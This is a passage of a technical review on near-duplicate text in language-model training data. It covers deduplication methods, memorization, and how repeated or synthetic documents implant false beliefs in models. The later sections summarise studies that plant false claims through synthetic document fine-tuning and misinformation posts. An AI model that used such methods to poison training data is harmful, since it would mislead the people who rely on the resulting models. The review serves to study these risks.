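The sample was also far from typical. Shilov and colleagues picked heavily repeated passages because they expected those to have the most near-duplicates, and they did not expect many for passages chosen at random. Still, SlimPajama contains more than 700,000 sequences that occur at least 1,000 times. The counts are scaled up from a scan of 5% of the data and do not distinguish versions in one document from versions in several.

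Texts with similar meanings also become more common as a collection grows. Kazdan and colleagues converted 190 million educational web pages into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent what a text is about, and found each page's nearest neighbour in samples of different sizes. The neighbours got closer at a predictable rate up to about a million pages, and much faster beyond 10 million. In a collection of pages written by language models, the faster rate began at about a tenth of the size. These results do not show how many pages are paraphrases, because close neighbours may only discuss the same subject.

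### Records, reports and instructions

Since ρ is an average over a whole passage, it can hide what happens to the few tokens that make a text sensitive. Whether a model memorizes those tokens depends on which parts change from copy to copy.

The clinic's letters have different dates but the same patient address, and the same words come before the address each time. Replacing one token in 100 left a ρ of 0.90, so ten letters that differ only in a short date should do almost as much as ten exact copies to make the model memorize the address. The repetition does little to make it memorize the dates, because each date appears in only one letter.

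Incident reports written from a template have the opposite pattern. A hospital might use the same 90 tokens in every report and fill in the name, the drug and the injury. The model would learn the template very well from hundreds of such reports, but each one trains it to predict a different name in the same place, so the copies don't add up to memorization of any one patient's details. An attacker could use the template as a prompt, but the model would probably complete it with a common name rather than a particular patient's. A patient who appears in many reports is an exception, because their name and details would repeat together.

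Light editing does little to prevent a model from memorizing hazardous instructions. Each repost of a procedure with one word in twenty changed counts as about 0.8 of an exact copy. If the versions give different temperatures or quantities, they train the model towards competing values, and it may recite the procedure fluently with a wrong number. Translations and thorough rewrites should add much less to recitation, but a capable model might still learn the procedure from them, which is a greater danger than recitation when the knowledge is hazardous. None of the planted passages contained hazardous text, so these conclusions are inferred from ordinary prose.

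Near-duplicates also make it harder to remove such knowledge afterwards. Unlearning methods try to make a trained model forget specific training texts without retraining it from scratch. Shilov and colleagues point out that if the model memorized something from a cluster of similar texts, forgetting one of them may leave the knowledge in place. They argue that unlearning will have to target the whole cluster.

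### Studies that count only exact copies

The curve that Carlini and colleagues measured on the Pile uses the number of exact copies, n. If near-duplicates count too, recitation depends instead on the number of effective copies. Suppose every passage has c effective copies for each exact one. The curve then becomes

share ≈ a + b · log(c · n) = (a + b · log c) + b · log n

The slope b stays the same, but the whole curve moves up. With c = 3.1, as in the SlimPajama calculation, a passage listed as having 100 copies would effectively have 310. The curve would then understate how many copies memorization requires.

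The slope is reliable only if c is the same for rare and common passages, which it probably isn't. In SlimPajama, the number of near-duplicates matched the number of exact copies at 8 edits for passages with 100 exact copies, 5 edits for those with 1,000, and 11 edits for those with 10,000. Near-duplicates could make the measured curve either too steep or too shallow, depending on the range of counts.

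The Pile has the same problem. The 2024 version of the mosaic memory study found that almost 30% of its repeated sequences had at least one version with no more than 4 tokens replaced. For 10% of them, these close versions were as numerous as the exact copies, so including them doubles the count even without looser versions.

Claims about text that occurs only once are the most vulnerable to this error, because a single unnoticed near-duplicate nearly doubles the model's exposure to the passage. Hubble is better protected because it assigned copy counts at random, so passages with no planted copies had, on average, as many near-duplicates left in the rest of the data as passages with 256 planted copies.

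## Deduplication methods and what each one misses

Lee and colleagues found that removing repeated text from C4 cut recitation about tenfold. But a deduplication program removes only text that fits its definition of a duplicate, and none catches every kind of repeat. Some programs compare whole documents, some compare paragraphs or strings, and a few look for repetition within one document at a time.

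Two invented examples illustrate the differences. The first is a repair page with 40 procedures of 100 tokens each. The same 50-token safety warning follows every procedure, so warnings make up a third of the page's 6,000 tokens. The second is a pair of 2,000-token policy documents that share only a 300-token passage.

### Comparing whole documents

The simplest method gives each document a hash, a short code calculated from its text. Identical documents get the same hash, so the program can keep one document per hash and delete the rest. But changing a single character changes the hash, so the method finds only exact copies. It leaves the repair page and both policy documents unchanged.

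To find duplicates, the makers of RealNews, a collection of news articles, hashed only the first 100 characters of each article. This method misses copies of a syndicated story that open with different place names. Lee and colleagues later found that 13.63% of the articles were near-duplicates.

MinHash, the usual method for finding near-duplicate documents, works in four steps:

1. The program splits each document into shingles, which are overlapping runs of, for example, five tokens. It lists each distinct shingle once.
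2. A hash function gives every shingle a random-looking number, and the program records the smallest number in each document. It does this with many hash functions, which gives each document a list of smallest numbers.
3. The program divides each list into b bands of r numbers.
4. If two documents agree on every number in at least one band, it treats them as a match. It then groups matching documents and keeps one from each group.

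The method estimates the Jaccard index, the share of all the shingles in two documents that occur in both:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

For any one hash function, the two documents have the same smallest number with probability J. This is because each shingle in the combined set is equally likely to get the smallest number, and a fraction J of them are in both documents. A whole band therefore agrees with probability J^r, and the chance that at least one band agrees is

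1 − (1 − J^r)^b

Locality-sensitive hashing matches documents by bands, so the program doesn't have to compare every pair. Alrashed and Orabona (2025), in *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, use 14 bands of 8 numbers. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, use 26 bands of 11, and Lee and colleagues use 450 bands of 20. The table gives the chance of a match under each setting.

| Similarity J | 14 bands of 8 | 26 bands of 11 | 450 bands of 20 |
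|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 21% | 9% | 2% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 67% | 76% |
| 0.80 | 92% | 90% | 99% |

The policy documents have 1,996 shingles each and share 296, so their Jaccard similarity J is 296 / (1,996 + 1,996 − 296), or about 0.08. With 14 bands of 8 hashes each, MinHash would match such a pair about once in 40 million tries. Two documents of this length would have to share a passage of about 1,780 tokens to reach a J of 0.8.

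MinHash also ignores how often a passage occurs within a page, because it lists each shingle only once. Suppose another site has the same 40 procedures but prints the warning once, at the end. The two pages have a J of about 0.89, so MinHash would almost certainly match them and delete one. Olmo 3's developers kept the most recently crawled page and others choose at random, so the amount of repetition doesn't affect which page is kept.

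Small edits lower J quickly because each changed token alters up to five shingles. Evenly spaced changes to one token in 45 lower J to 0.8. With the 13-token shingles in *Scaling Language Models*, changing one in 117 is enough. A copy with one token in 20 changed has a J of about 0.6, so the settings in the table would miss it 79% to 98% of the time, even though it adds about 80% as much to memorization as an exact copy.

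### Finding shared paragraphs and strings

A Bloom filter is a compact record of text that a program has already processed. It starts as a long row of zeros. To record a shingle, the program hashes it in several ways and puts a 1 at each resulting position. To check a shingle later, the program hashes it the same way and treats it as a repeat if every position holds a 1. This catches every recorded shingle, but it sometimes flags a new one as a repeat.

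The pipeline in *FLUX* (2026) deduplicates text by paragraph. It discards a paragraph if more than 80% of its shingles are already on record, and it records shingles only from the paragraphs it keeps. If a document has too many duplicate paragraphs, the pipeline deletes the whole document.

On the repair page, such a filter would keep the first warning and discard the other 39 if it records each paragraph before checking the next. Since 39 of the page's 80 paragraphs would then be duplicates, it might delete the whole page. In the policy documents, the filter would remove the shared passage from the second document if the passage is a paragraph of its own, but would keep it if it is part of a 400-token paragraph, because only about 75% of that paragraph's shingles would already be recorded.

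Suffix arrays find repeated strings without relying on paragraph breaks. A suffix is everything from one position to the end of a text. A program joins all the documents into one long text and sorts the suffixes of that text alphabetically. For "banana", the order is a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana. Suffixes that begin with the same string are near each other in the sorted list, as "ana" and "anana" are, so the program can find repeats by comparing neighbours.

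Lee and colleagues look for repeated strings of at least 50 tokens. In C4, 7.18% of tokens belonged to such a string, while MinHash marked 3.04% of documents as near-duplicates. The methods overlap, since 77% of the documents that MinHash removed also contained a repeated 50-token string. Lee and colleagues define a duplicate as a string that two documents share. But the suffix array covers all the documents joined together, so a program that doesn't check document boundaries will also find copies within one document.

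In *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023) tested four ways to handle repeated strings once they have been found, using models with a billion weights. The table shows what each would do to the two examples, and the average benchmark score when the developers had not run MinHash first.

| Option | Repair page | Policy documents | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the repeated string | Loses all 40 warnings | Both lose the passage | 47.2 |
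| Mask it, so that it doesn't count towards the loss | Keeps the warnings, but the model isn't trained to predict them | Both keep the passage, but the model isn't trained to predict it | 45.8 |
| Drop a document if over 20% of it is repeated | Deleted | Both kept whole | 48.0 |
| Drop any document with a repeated string | Deleted | Both deleted | 47.8 |

The score was 43.5 with no deduplication and 46.6 with MinHash alone. Penedo and colleagues cut repeated strings out of documents because dropping whole documents would have left too little text. Their program deletes every copy of a repeated string, including the first. If the repair page reached this stage, the model would train on 40 procedures with no warnings. A warning one token shorter would fall below the program's minimum length for deletion, so all 40 copies would stay.

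### Comparing meanings

Embedding-based removal looks for documents with similar content, even if the wording differs. A separate model converts each document into an embedding. A program then sorts the embeddings into clusters, looks for close neighbours within each cluster, and keeps one document from each group of close neighbours.

Li and colleagues tried embedding-based deduplication on about 100 million web documents. They used 11,000 clusters and discarded 25% of the data, but the resulting model was worse. They suspect that the choice of embedding model matters a lot, and they did not pursue the method because of the amount of computing it required.

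Embeddings may catch paraphrases, and also translations if the embedding model handles several languages. They would probably miss the policy passage because it is only 15% of each document. The repair page gets a single embedding, so the method cannot detect repeats within it.

### Filters for repetition within a document

Gopher's developers also used a filter that examines one document at a time. They wanted to remove poor-quality pages, and they suspected that repetitive training text makes models repeat themselves. The filter deletes a whole document if it exceeds any of the limits below, where an n-gram is a run of n words.

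| Measurement within one document | Limit |
|---|---|
| Share of lines that are duplicates | 30% |
| Share of paragraphs that are duplicates | 30% |
| Share of characters in duplicate lines | 20% |
| Share of characters in duplicate paragraphs | 20% |
| Share of characters in the most common 2-, 3- or 4-gram | 20%, 18%, 16% |
| Share of characters in repeated 5-, 6-, 7-, 8-, 9- or 10-grams | 15%, 14%, 13%, 12%, 11%, 10% |

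The repair page fails several of these tests because a third of its text is repeated 10-grams, so the filter would delete all 40 procedures along with the warnings. It would also delete the log file in the earlier example, where a secret key takes up 25 of every 60 tokens. But the limits are proportions, so a long document can contain many repeats and still pass. The 40 warnings would fall below the 10-gram limit in a document of more than 20,000 tokens. A book with a 100-token copyright trap planted 100 times would also narrowly pass, since the traps make up about 9% of its text.

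According to *Scaling Language Models*, the developers used this filter only on their own web collection and not on books, news or code. Other projects have changed the limits, so the same page can be acceptable in one training set but not in another. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) includes a version whose limits fall from 8% for 5-grams to 3% for 10-grams. *The German Commons* (2025) lists limits of 37% to 39% for these measurements, which the repair page would pass.

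Another method removes the repeats and keeps the page. In *Fine PT-PT Web*, Vinagre, Guerra and colleagues (2026) removed very short lines and all but one copy of each repeated line from Portuguese web pages before applying Gopher's filter. In a test collection, this raised the number of documents that passed all the filters by 19%, from 9.19 million to 10.94 million. Removing repeated lines accounted for 1.02 million of the extra documents. If each warning were a single line, the repair page would keep its procedures and one copy of the warning.

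Little evidence exists on how common these repeats are in long documents. *Institutional Books* (2026) reports a search for duplicate paragraphs in a large collection of scanned books, run after an earlier step had removed nearly 2 million duplicate pages. The search found about 51 million clusters of duplicate paragraphs. Most were spread across several volumes, but about 1.9 million contained paragraphs that repeat within the same book. About 43% of the books had no duplicate paragraphs of either kind.

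### The Olmo 3 pipeline

Ettinger and colleagues, for example, combined these methods to prepare training data for Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. They started with 252.6 billion web documents and first applied quality filters, one of which removed 32.1 billion documents for repetition within a page. They then deduplicated the data in three stages. To save computation, they ran the last two stages separately on portions of the data called shards.

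| Stage | Where it looked for copies | Documents left |
|---|---|---|
| Quality filters | Within each page | 38.7 billion |
| Whole-document hashing | Entire collection | 12.8 billion |
| MinHash | Within each of 32 shards | 9.8 billion |
| Fuzzy suffix array | Within each of 56 or 57 shards | 9.7 billion |

In the MinHash stage, the researchers checked the actual Jaccard similarity of most matches. This matters because if document A matches B and B matches C, all three end up in one group, even if A and C have little in common.

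The last stage removed few documents but 14% of the remaining text. It looked for repeated strings of at least 500 bytes, or about 115 tokens of English. Ordinary suffix-array deduplication leaves short unique fragments between the strings it deletes. The fuzzy version deletes a whole stretch of text if it begins and ends with repeated strings and those strings cover at least 80% of it. For example, it would delete a 40-byte name between two 600-byte pieces of repeated boilerplate. This could remove private details from forms that share a long template.

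The repetition filter would probably delete the repair page before deduplication began. If the page passed the filter, all 40 warnings would stay, because each is only about 220 bytes long. The policy passage is long enough, at about 1,300 bytes, but the program would find it only if both documents were in the same shard, which happens less than 2% of the time with random assignment.

Ettinger and colleagues write in their main text that when the program finds a string, at least one copy stays in the collection, but in the appendix they write that it removes every copy except those in other shards. If the appendix is right, both policy documents would lose the passage.

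For their collection of scientific PDFs, which contains many very long documents, they describe a MinHash stage but no search for repeated strings. Repeats within a report or book would therefore be more likely to survive than repeats on a web page.

The table summarizes how the methods treat different kinds of repeat, assuming that all the copies are in the same shard.

| Method | Exact copy of a document | Warning repeated on one page | Passage shared by two documents | Copy with one token in 20 changed | Translation |
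|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-document hash | Found | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| MinHash | Found | Missed | Missed | Usually missed | Missed |
| Bloom filter on paragraphs | Found | Found | Found if it fills most of a paragraph | Usually missed | Missed |
| Suffix array, 50 tokens | Found | Found if the program includes repeats within documents | Found | Missed | Missed |
| Olmo 3's fuzzy suffix array | Found | Missed, too short | Found | Missed | Missed |
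| Embeddings | Found | Missed | Usually missed | Usually found | Sometimes found |
| Gopher's repetition filter | Missed | Found, and deletes the page | Missed | Missed | Missed |

### Copies in different shards

Dividing the data into shards mostly protects passages with few copies. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, work out the effect for C copies assigned at random to N shards. If the program deletes every copy that shares a shard with another, the expected number left is

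C × (1 − 1/N)^(C − 1)

because a copy survives only if the other C − 1 copies all land in other shards. The table applies this to 57 shards and adds the result if the program keeps one copy in each shard.

| Copies before deduplication | Left if the program deletes all copies it matches | Left if it keeps one per shard |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 8.5 | 9.2 |
| 100 | 17 | 47 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 57 |

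Complete deletion leaves more copies of a passage that started with 100 than of one that started with 1,000. Keeping one copy per shard leaves up to 57 copies, close to the 64 that were almost always detectable in the Hubble experiment. Olmo 3 trained on far more text than the Hubble models, so 57 copies would probably have less effect. Even so, a passage is not necessarily rare after deduplication.

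The calculation treats each copy separately, but all 40 warnings on the repair page are in the same shard, so sharding does not prevent them from being matched with each other. A suffix array that includes repeats within documents will therefore find them more reliably than it would find 40 copies on separate pages.

Penedo and colleagues divided their data into 100 parts and kept a list of the web addresses they had retained. They used the list to remove later crawls of the same pages from other parts. This method misses copies of a page on other websites.

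### Translations and restored copies

Methods that compare wording cannot match a passage with its translation, so MinHash would treat a dangerous procedure in five languages as five unrelated documents. Kazdan and colleagues argue that translations act more like exact copies in more capable models. If they are right, missing translations will become a bigger problem.

Developers also put copies back after removing them. Olmo 3's developers removed duplicates thoroughly so that they could choose which documents to repeat. They then sorted the web pages by estimated quality and repeated the best ones up to seven times. They also expanded a collection of mathematical web pages from 34.1 billion tokens to 152 billion, about 4.5 times its original size.

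Each of these repeats is a copy of a whole document. If a page that states a false claim ranks among the best 5%, the model may train on it seven times, even if deduplication left only one copy. This also multiplies repeats within a page. Seven copies of a page that repeats a warning 40 times contain the warning 280 times, though the model has to predict it without an earlier instance in view far fewer times than that.

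Searching directly for private data, rather than for repeated text, can catch a phone number that occurs only once, which deduplication would miss. Vinagre and colleagues replaced email addresses, phone numbers and public IP addresses in their web text. Ettinger and colleagues used language models to find PDFs with sensitive personal details and removed 4.9% of the collection at that stage.

### What repeated documents cost

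Repeated documents increase memorization and can also make a model worse at predicting new text. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured this second effect in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, using models with 34 million to 344 million weights. "Internal" in the title means within the training set. They repeated whole documents at random points in training and did not study repeats within a document.

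In every run with repeats, 10% of the training tokens came from repeated documents. That 10% ranged from a few copies of many documents to thousands of copies of very few, and results were worst in the middle of the range. The model with 344 million weights did worst with about 155 copies of a pool of 4.5 million tokens, and the smallest model did worst with about 1,400 copies of a pool of 50,000 tokens.

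A likely reason is that a model has limited capacity. A few copies of many documents are almost as useful as new text, and a tiny pool of repeated text takes little capacity to memorize. A medium-sized pool repeats often enough for the model to memorize it and is large enough to leave less capacity for learning general patterns. Chudnovsky and colleagues found the same kind of peak in a simple linear regression with repeated examples, so the peak doesn't depend on how transformers work.

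At the worst settings, loss on new text was 1.0% to 4.2% higher than without repeats. To express this as wasted computing, the researchers fitted a curve to models trained without repeats:

L(C) = E + K · C^(−γ)

Here L is the loss, C is the amount of computing, E is the lowest loss the curve can reach, and K and γ are constants. Solving for C gives the computing that a run without repeats would need to reach the same loss:

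C* = (K / (L − E))^(1/γ)

The fitted γ is 0.317, so the exponent 1/γ is about 3.2, and a 13% rise in L − E lowers C* by about a third. The largest model showed roughly this loss, performing only as well as a model trained with 67% of the compute and no repeats. For the smallest model, the figure was 81%. The curve was fitted to only six models, and the researchers treat these percentages as estimates. They are more confident that an intermediate number of copies does the most harm.

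The most harmful number of copies fell as models grew, following roughly

R ≈ 2.31 × 10¹⁰ / N^0.96

where N is the number of weights. For a model with 7 billion weights, this gives about 8 copies, close to the seven that Olmo 3's developers allowed. But such a model is 20 times larger than any in the experiment, and Chudnovsky and colleagues warn against using the formula for exact predictions at very large sizes.

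### When removing more text makes a model worse

Removing as many repeats as possible might avoid wasted computing, and Penedo and colleagues found some support for doing so. When they deduplicated four existing training sets, average benchmark accuracy rose by 0.2 to 2.9 percentage points. But later results suggest that it matters which copies a developer removes.

Wang and colleagues, at Tencent, first measured how much repeated text remained after MinHash deduplication of documents across an entire collection. They divided the text into lines and replaced numbers with placeholders, so that lines differing only in a date or price would match. Only 54.2% of the text was in lines that occurred once. Another 21.8% was in lines that occurred two to four times, and 11.1% in lines that occurred more than 20 times. The most repeated lines were mainly menus, adverts and licences. Lines with a few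 copies included ordinary paragraphs, quotations and reposts.

The researchers therefore decided to keep more copies of text that is short or repeats only a few times. Their rule for the number of copies to keep is

T = ⌈1 + (g − 1) · α⌉

where g = C(1 − 1/N)^(C − 1) and α = max(0, 1 − L/512). This g is the sharding formula from above, but N is now a setting, which they put at about 33. C is the number of copies in the whole collection, L is the length in characters, and the brackets mean rounding up. For text of 512 characters or more, α is 0 and the rule keeps one copy.

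If the warning on the repair page is one sentence of about 220 characters and occurs nowhere else, the rule allows 8 copies. But all 40 would stay, because the program keeps or removes a document's copies together when the cutoff falls among them. If documents earlier in the list also contained the warning and had used up the allowance, the program would remove all 40. In the policy documents, each sentence occurs twice, and the rule keeps both copies of any sentence shorter than 512 characters. A method designed to control repetition may therefore do nothing about repeats within a page.

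Replacing numbers with placeholders also helps the program match templates, but it makes "take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" look identical. The program could then delete the correct dose as a duplicate and keep the wrong one.

Wang and colleagues compared their rule with other methods on a large collection of educational web pages. They trained models with 30 billion weights, about 3 billion of them active for each token, and tested the models on eight benchmarks. Two of these, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, test factual knowledge.

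| Deduplication | Average of eight | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.89 | 25.87 | 78.75 |
| MinHash | 51.51 | 27.65 | 77.92 |
| MinHash, then suffix array | 52.79 | 28.67 | 78.06 |
| MinHash, then one copy of each chunk | 52.14 | 24.32 | 77.36 |
| MinHash, then the new rule | 52.90 | 28.14 | 78.89 |
| The new rule alone | 52.92 | 27.01 | 78.06 |

The new rule scored only about 0.1 points higher than suffix arrays, too small a difference to mean much without repeated runs. Comparing the new rule with keeping one copy is more informative, because both methods divide and match the text in the same way. Keeping one copy gave the lowest score on both tests of factual knowledge. This may be because a moderate number of repeats helps a model recall facts, or because strict removal leaves gaps that make the remaining text harder to learn from, but the experiment cannot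 separate these explanations.

MinHash alone slightly lowered the average, even though it removed 84% of the text. But each model trained on only 295 billion tokens, less than 5% of the original 6.28 trillion, so a document with ten copies in the original collection would appear less than once in training on average. A longer run would include more copies, so removing them might help more. *Scaling Language Models* contains a similar warning about tests on small samples.

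Wang and colleagues also describe an earlier result from FineWeb, another web collection. Removing all but one copy of each line across the entire collection produced worse models than applying MinHash to each crawl separately. Deduplicating across the whole collection finds more repeats, but it also removes useful text that appears in several crawls.

### Giving copied documents more or less weight

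Developers can also change how often training uses a document, rather than only keeping or deleting copies. In *SoftDedup*, He, Xiong and colleagues keep all the data but train less often on text that closely resembles much of the rest. Vinagre and colleagues keep one document from each cluster of near-duplicates and record a weight that rises with cluster size, so that developers can repeat widely copied documents in training. They cap the weight for very large clusters, which often consist of spam or boilerplate.

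These approaches are easier to reconcile if a few copies are a sign of useful text and thousands are a sign of a template. Alrashed and Orabona tested a related idea on Arabic, Turkish and Hindi web text. They kept only documents that appeared in at least two independently built collections, reasoning that more than one team had judged them worth keeping. For Arabic, the model trained on these documents scored 0.161 on average, compared with 0.154 for the model trained on the best single collection.

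Repeating good data can also be better than adding weaker data. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, found that up to ten passes over a heavily filtered set could produce a better model than one pass over a set ten times as large. This required adjusting the training method. The finding concerns general performance, but ten passes give the model ten chances to memorize any private details left in the data.

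A large cluster shows that people or programs copied a document, not that it is accurate. If 30 websites reprint a false story about a vaccine and deduplication reduces it to one copy, weighting that copy by cluster size could increase the story's influence again. A correction published on only one site would get no such increase.

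## When a repeated claim becomes a believed claim

If 30 websites reprint a false story about a vaccine, a model trained on all 30 copies will not necessarily believe it. Repetition leads to belief only if the model stores the wording, can recall the claim when someone asks about it in different words, and treats it as true in its decisions as well as its answers. There is good evidence that models store wording repeated across separate documents. It is much less certain that they go on to recall the claim or believe it, and in several experiments models stored a text well but could make little use of it.

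### Stored wording that a model cannot use

Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained some models on documents about invented events and others on fact sheets listing each event's people, places and other details. The models trained on fact sheets memorized most of the sheets but improved less on multiple-choice questions about the events than the models trained on documents, even though the fact sheets seem to be the clearest source. This could be because the fact sheets were uniformly worded, or because each one was repeated more often in training, since there were far fewer fact sheets than documents.

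The gains from the documents are also hard to interpret, because accuracy rose almost as much on questions about events the researchers left out of training. Part of the gain may come from the models learning what invented events tend to be like.

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues made a more direct comparison in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (2026). They fine-tuned Qwen3 models on invented facts, such as the claim that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. One method repeated the same sentence in two fixed formats. The other used 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact.

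The researchers graded the answers to new questions in two ways. Lenient grading accepted any answer that stated the fact, while strict grading required the right conclusion. One question was whether a Zorvathine container would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. An answer that only stated the melting rule would pass lenient grading but fail strict grading. Lenient accuracy was 26 to 28 percentage points higher than strict accuracy after training on the repeated sentence, compared with a gap of 3 to 4 points after training on varied examples.

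Training longer on the repeated sentence did not consistently help with questions that required using the fact. Some of the varied examples spelled out consequences, which might have given the varied set an unfair advantage, but the gap still fell from 27.4 points to 5.4 when the researchers used 24 varied prompts that only asked for the fact.

O'Neill and colleagues then taught a model 20 facts in sequence. By the end, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the first 19 facts if all its training used repeated sentences, and 46% if all of it used varied examples. A further test showed that the difference came from how the later facts were taught, so drilling a model on one sentence can damage its recall of facts it learned earlier. Even when the model failed every question about a fact after repeated-sentence training, the original statement of that fact typically kept 69% of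 the log-probability it had gained.

### Restating a fact instead of repeating it

The best-known result on restatement comes from Allen-Zhu and Li, who trained models on synthetic biographies. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding paraphrases raised recall of the biographical facts from 9.7% to 96.6%.

Lee, Huang and colleagues ran a similar test with more complex material, using 36 computer science papers, US court opinions and medical case reports published after their models' training data ended. They had a language model rewrite each document as a blog post, a textbook chapter and a question-and-answer exchange. They call these versions auxiliary views because each one explains the content from a new angle, whereas a paraphrase changes only the wording. They kept the total amount of text about each document the same, so adding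 views meant using fewer copies of the original.

The table shows results for OLMo 2 7B after 100 training steps in a setup close to its original one. The second column gives the log-probability of exact phrases from the source, and values closer to zero mean the model predicts the phrase better. The inference questions require combining facts.

| Added text | Exact phrases | Factual questions | Inference questions |
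|---|---|---|---|
| None | −16.30 | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Original only | −10.00 | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Original and 9 paraphrases | −10.33 | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Original, paraphrases and views | −9.56 | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| Views only | −11.99 | 42.3% | 50.9% |

The model trained only on the views predicted the original phrases worse than the other trained models did, but it answered the most questions correctly. Leaked answers probably do not explain this, because the phrases the tests asked for appeared less often in the views than in the originals.

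Paraphrases alone hardly helped in this setup, but they did help models with at least 7 billion weights when each update used a smaller batch of text. With a batch size of 64, repeating the original stopped improving scores on inference questions after about 20 exposures, while paraphrases kept improving them until about 40. Lee, Huang and colleagues think differences in batch size explain why earlier studies disagreed about paraphrasing. Auxiliary views gave little benefit to a model with 1 billion weights, and the benefit grew with model size.

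The same pattern appears when models learn rules rather than facts. In *Internalized Experience* (2026), Long, Dai and colleagues trained a small model on examples of actions in artificial worlds. They increased the number of distinct examples from 50 to 1,600 while keeping the number of training steps fixed, so each example was repeated less often. Accuracy at identifying valid actions rose from 39.0% to 61.8%.

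A model should therefore recite a false story more easily after training on thirty reprints of it, but recall the story's claim more easily after training on a news item, a forum answer and a health guide that make the claim in different ways. Deduplication is also most likely to miss these varied versions.

### Tests for belief

A model that can answer questions about a claim may still not treat it as true. *Believe It or Not* describes a set of tests for this and applies them mainly to synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on generated articles, textbook passages and other texts that all assume a chosen claim is true. A typical run used 40,000 such documents of about 500 tokens each, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

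The tests cover three aspects of belief:

- **Use in other tasks.** After teaching a model that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F, the researchers had it write code for a smart oven.
- **Resistance to challenge.** They told the model that its recent training had included something false, or had another model argue against the claim for four turns.
- **Internal representation.** They checked whether the model's internal activity for the claim resembled its activity for true statements.

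Plausible false claims often passed all three tests. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were less stable. One model used a false law of gravity to solve physics problems but identified the law as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

When the researchers also varied the number of training documents, models usually began to favor the false claim between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. With the total fixed at 40,000, making the documents less diverse had little effect on models' answers to direct questions but considerably reduced how far they applied the claim elsewhere.

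Exact repeats could replace many of the distinct documents if the claim was plausible. For one implausible claim, however, training on 2,000 documents about 20 times each instead of 40,000 documents once each lowered belief from 80% to 50%. It made no difference whether the documents attributed the claim to well-known institutions, invented ones or none.

### When true and false statements compete

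Most false claims on the web coexist with true claims that contradict them. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka varied the proportion of each in *Layer of Truth* (2026). They continued training Qwen2.5 models (0.5 billion to 7 billion weights) on short texts about 52 topics, mostly general knowledge. Each text gave either the correct answer or a false one that was fixed for each topic, such as Marseille as the capital of France. The texts were worded in different styles and formats, and 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% of them were false.

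They measured belief as the difference between two log-probabilities:

ΔLL = log p(true answer | question) − log p(false answer | question)

A negative value means that the model prefers the false answer. The paper also classifies the models' written answers as correct, false or ambiguous. When 10% of the texts were false, 5% to 9% of the answers were false. This rose to 27% to 33% with 50% false texts, and to more than 55%, and at most about 64%, with 90% or 100% false texts. The abstract gives the 55% figure for the whole range from 50% to 100% false texts, but the detailed results support it only at the upper end.

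Ambiguous answers typically made up 25% to 35% of the total. Of the clear answers, roughly 7% to 14% were false when 10% of the training texts were false, and 36% to 51% were false when half of the texts were. A model that reproduced the proportions in its training text would give similar results. The models' earlier knowledge of these facts seems to have done little to prevent false answers.

This may overstate the danger for ordinary training, because these models trained only on statements about the chosen facts. Some of the damage was also more general. One model replaced "puck" with "ball" in a question about ice hockey and often ignored instructions about the format of its answer.

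*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) points out another problem with comparing only two answers. Suppose half the training texts give the correct answer and the rest are divided equally among N wrong ones. A model that reproduces these frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong answer 0.5/N. If N is at least 2, it prefers the correct answer in every comparison, even though half its answers would be false. Layer of Truth avoids this problem by using a single false alternative. By the same arithmetic, one false claim repeated across many texts competes with the truth better than different false claims spread across the same number of texts.

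### The bushfire posts

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, traced the effects of a real-world false claim beyond a model's direct answers. In January 2020, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales, Australia, had arrested more than 180 people for arson during that season's bushfires. In fact, police had taken legal action against 183 people and had charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires.

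The researchers trained a small model on data that included 100 short passages based on the posts. These passages made up 1.76% of the training tokens. For comparison, they trained other copies of the model on corrected versions of the posts or on neutral text. They ran each condition three times. The model is listed as Qwen3.5 in the paper's main text but as Qwen2.5, with 1.5 billion weights, in the appendix.

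They then asked how many people police had charged over deliberately lit fires. Sixteen questions in each of three runs gave 48 replies. A fixed rule checked whether each reply was above 50 and whether it was above 100, as an official might when deciding how to respond. The correct number, 24, is below both, so each reply could produce up to two wrong decisions, for a maximum of 96.

| Measure, after training on the false posts | A quarter of the way through | At the end |
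|---|---|---|
| Replies of exactly 183 | 22 of 48 | 3 of 48 |
| Wrong decisions | 78 of 96 | 86 of 96 |

Of the 22 early replies of 183, 15 had become 133 by the end. A recitation test would count 133 as a sign that the model had forgotten the post, so by that measure the problem had almost disappeared. But the decision rule treats 133 the same as 183, and 90% of the decisions were wrong.

The false posts did not cause all of these errors. At the end of training, the models trained on neutral text produced 68 wrong decisions and those trained on corrected posts produced 48. Errors had risen by 13 after training on neutral text and by 8 after training on the false posts, so the misinformation probably did not cause the rise. The final totals are better evidence of an effect, because the models trained on the false posts produced 18 more wrong decisions than those trained on neutral text and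 38 more than those trained on corrected posts. These are small numbers from three runs, and each pair of decisions depends on one reply. The models also supplied only the number, and the fixed rule made the decision.

### A false story with the right number

Tian and Rizoiu also asked the models for summaries, opinions and short briefings about the fires. In 15 of 36 answers, models trained on the false posts stated that police had arrested people for arson, compared with 1 answer after neutral training and 3 after corrected training. Only 7 of the 15 gave the number of arrests as 183, while others gave 13, 18 or 133.

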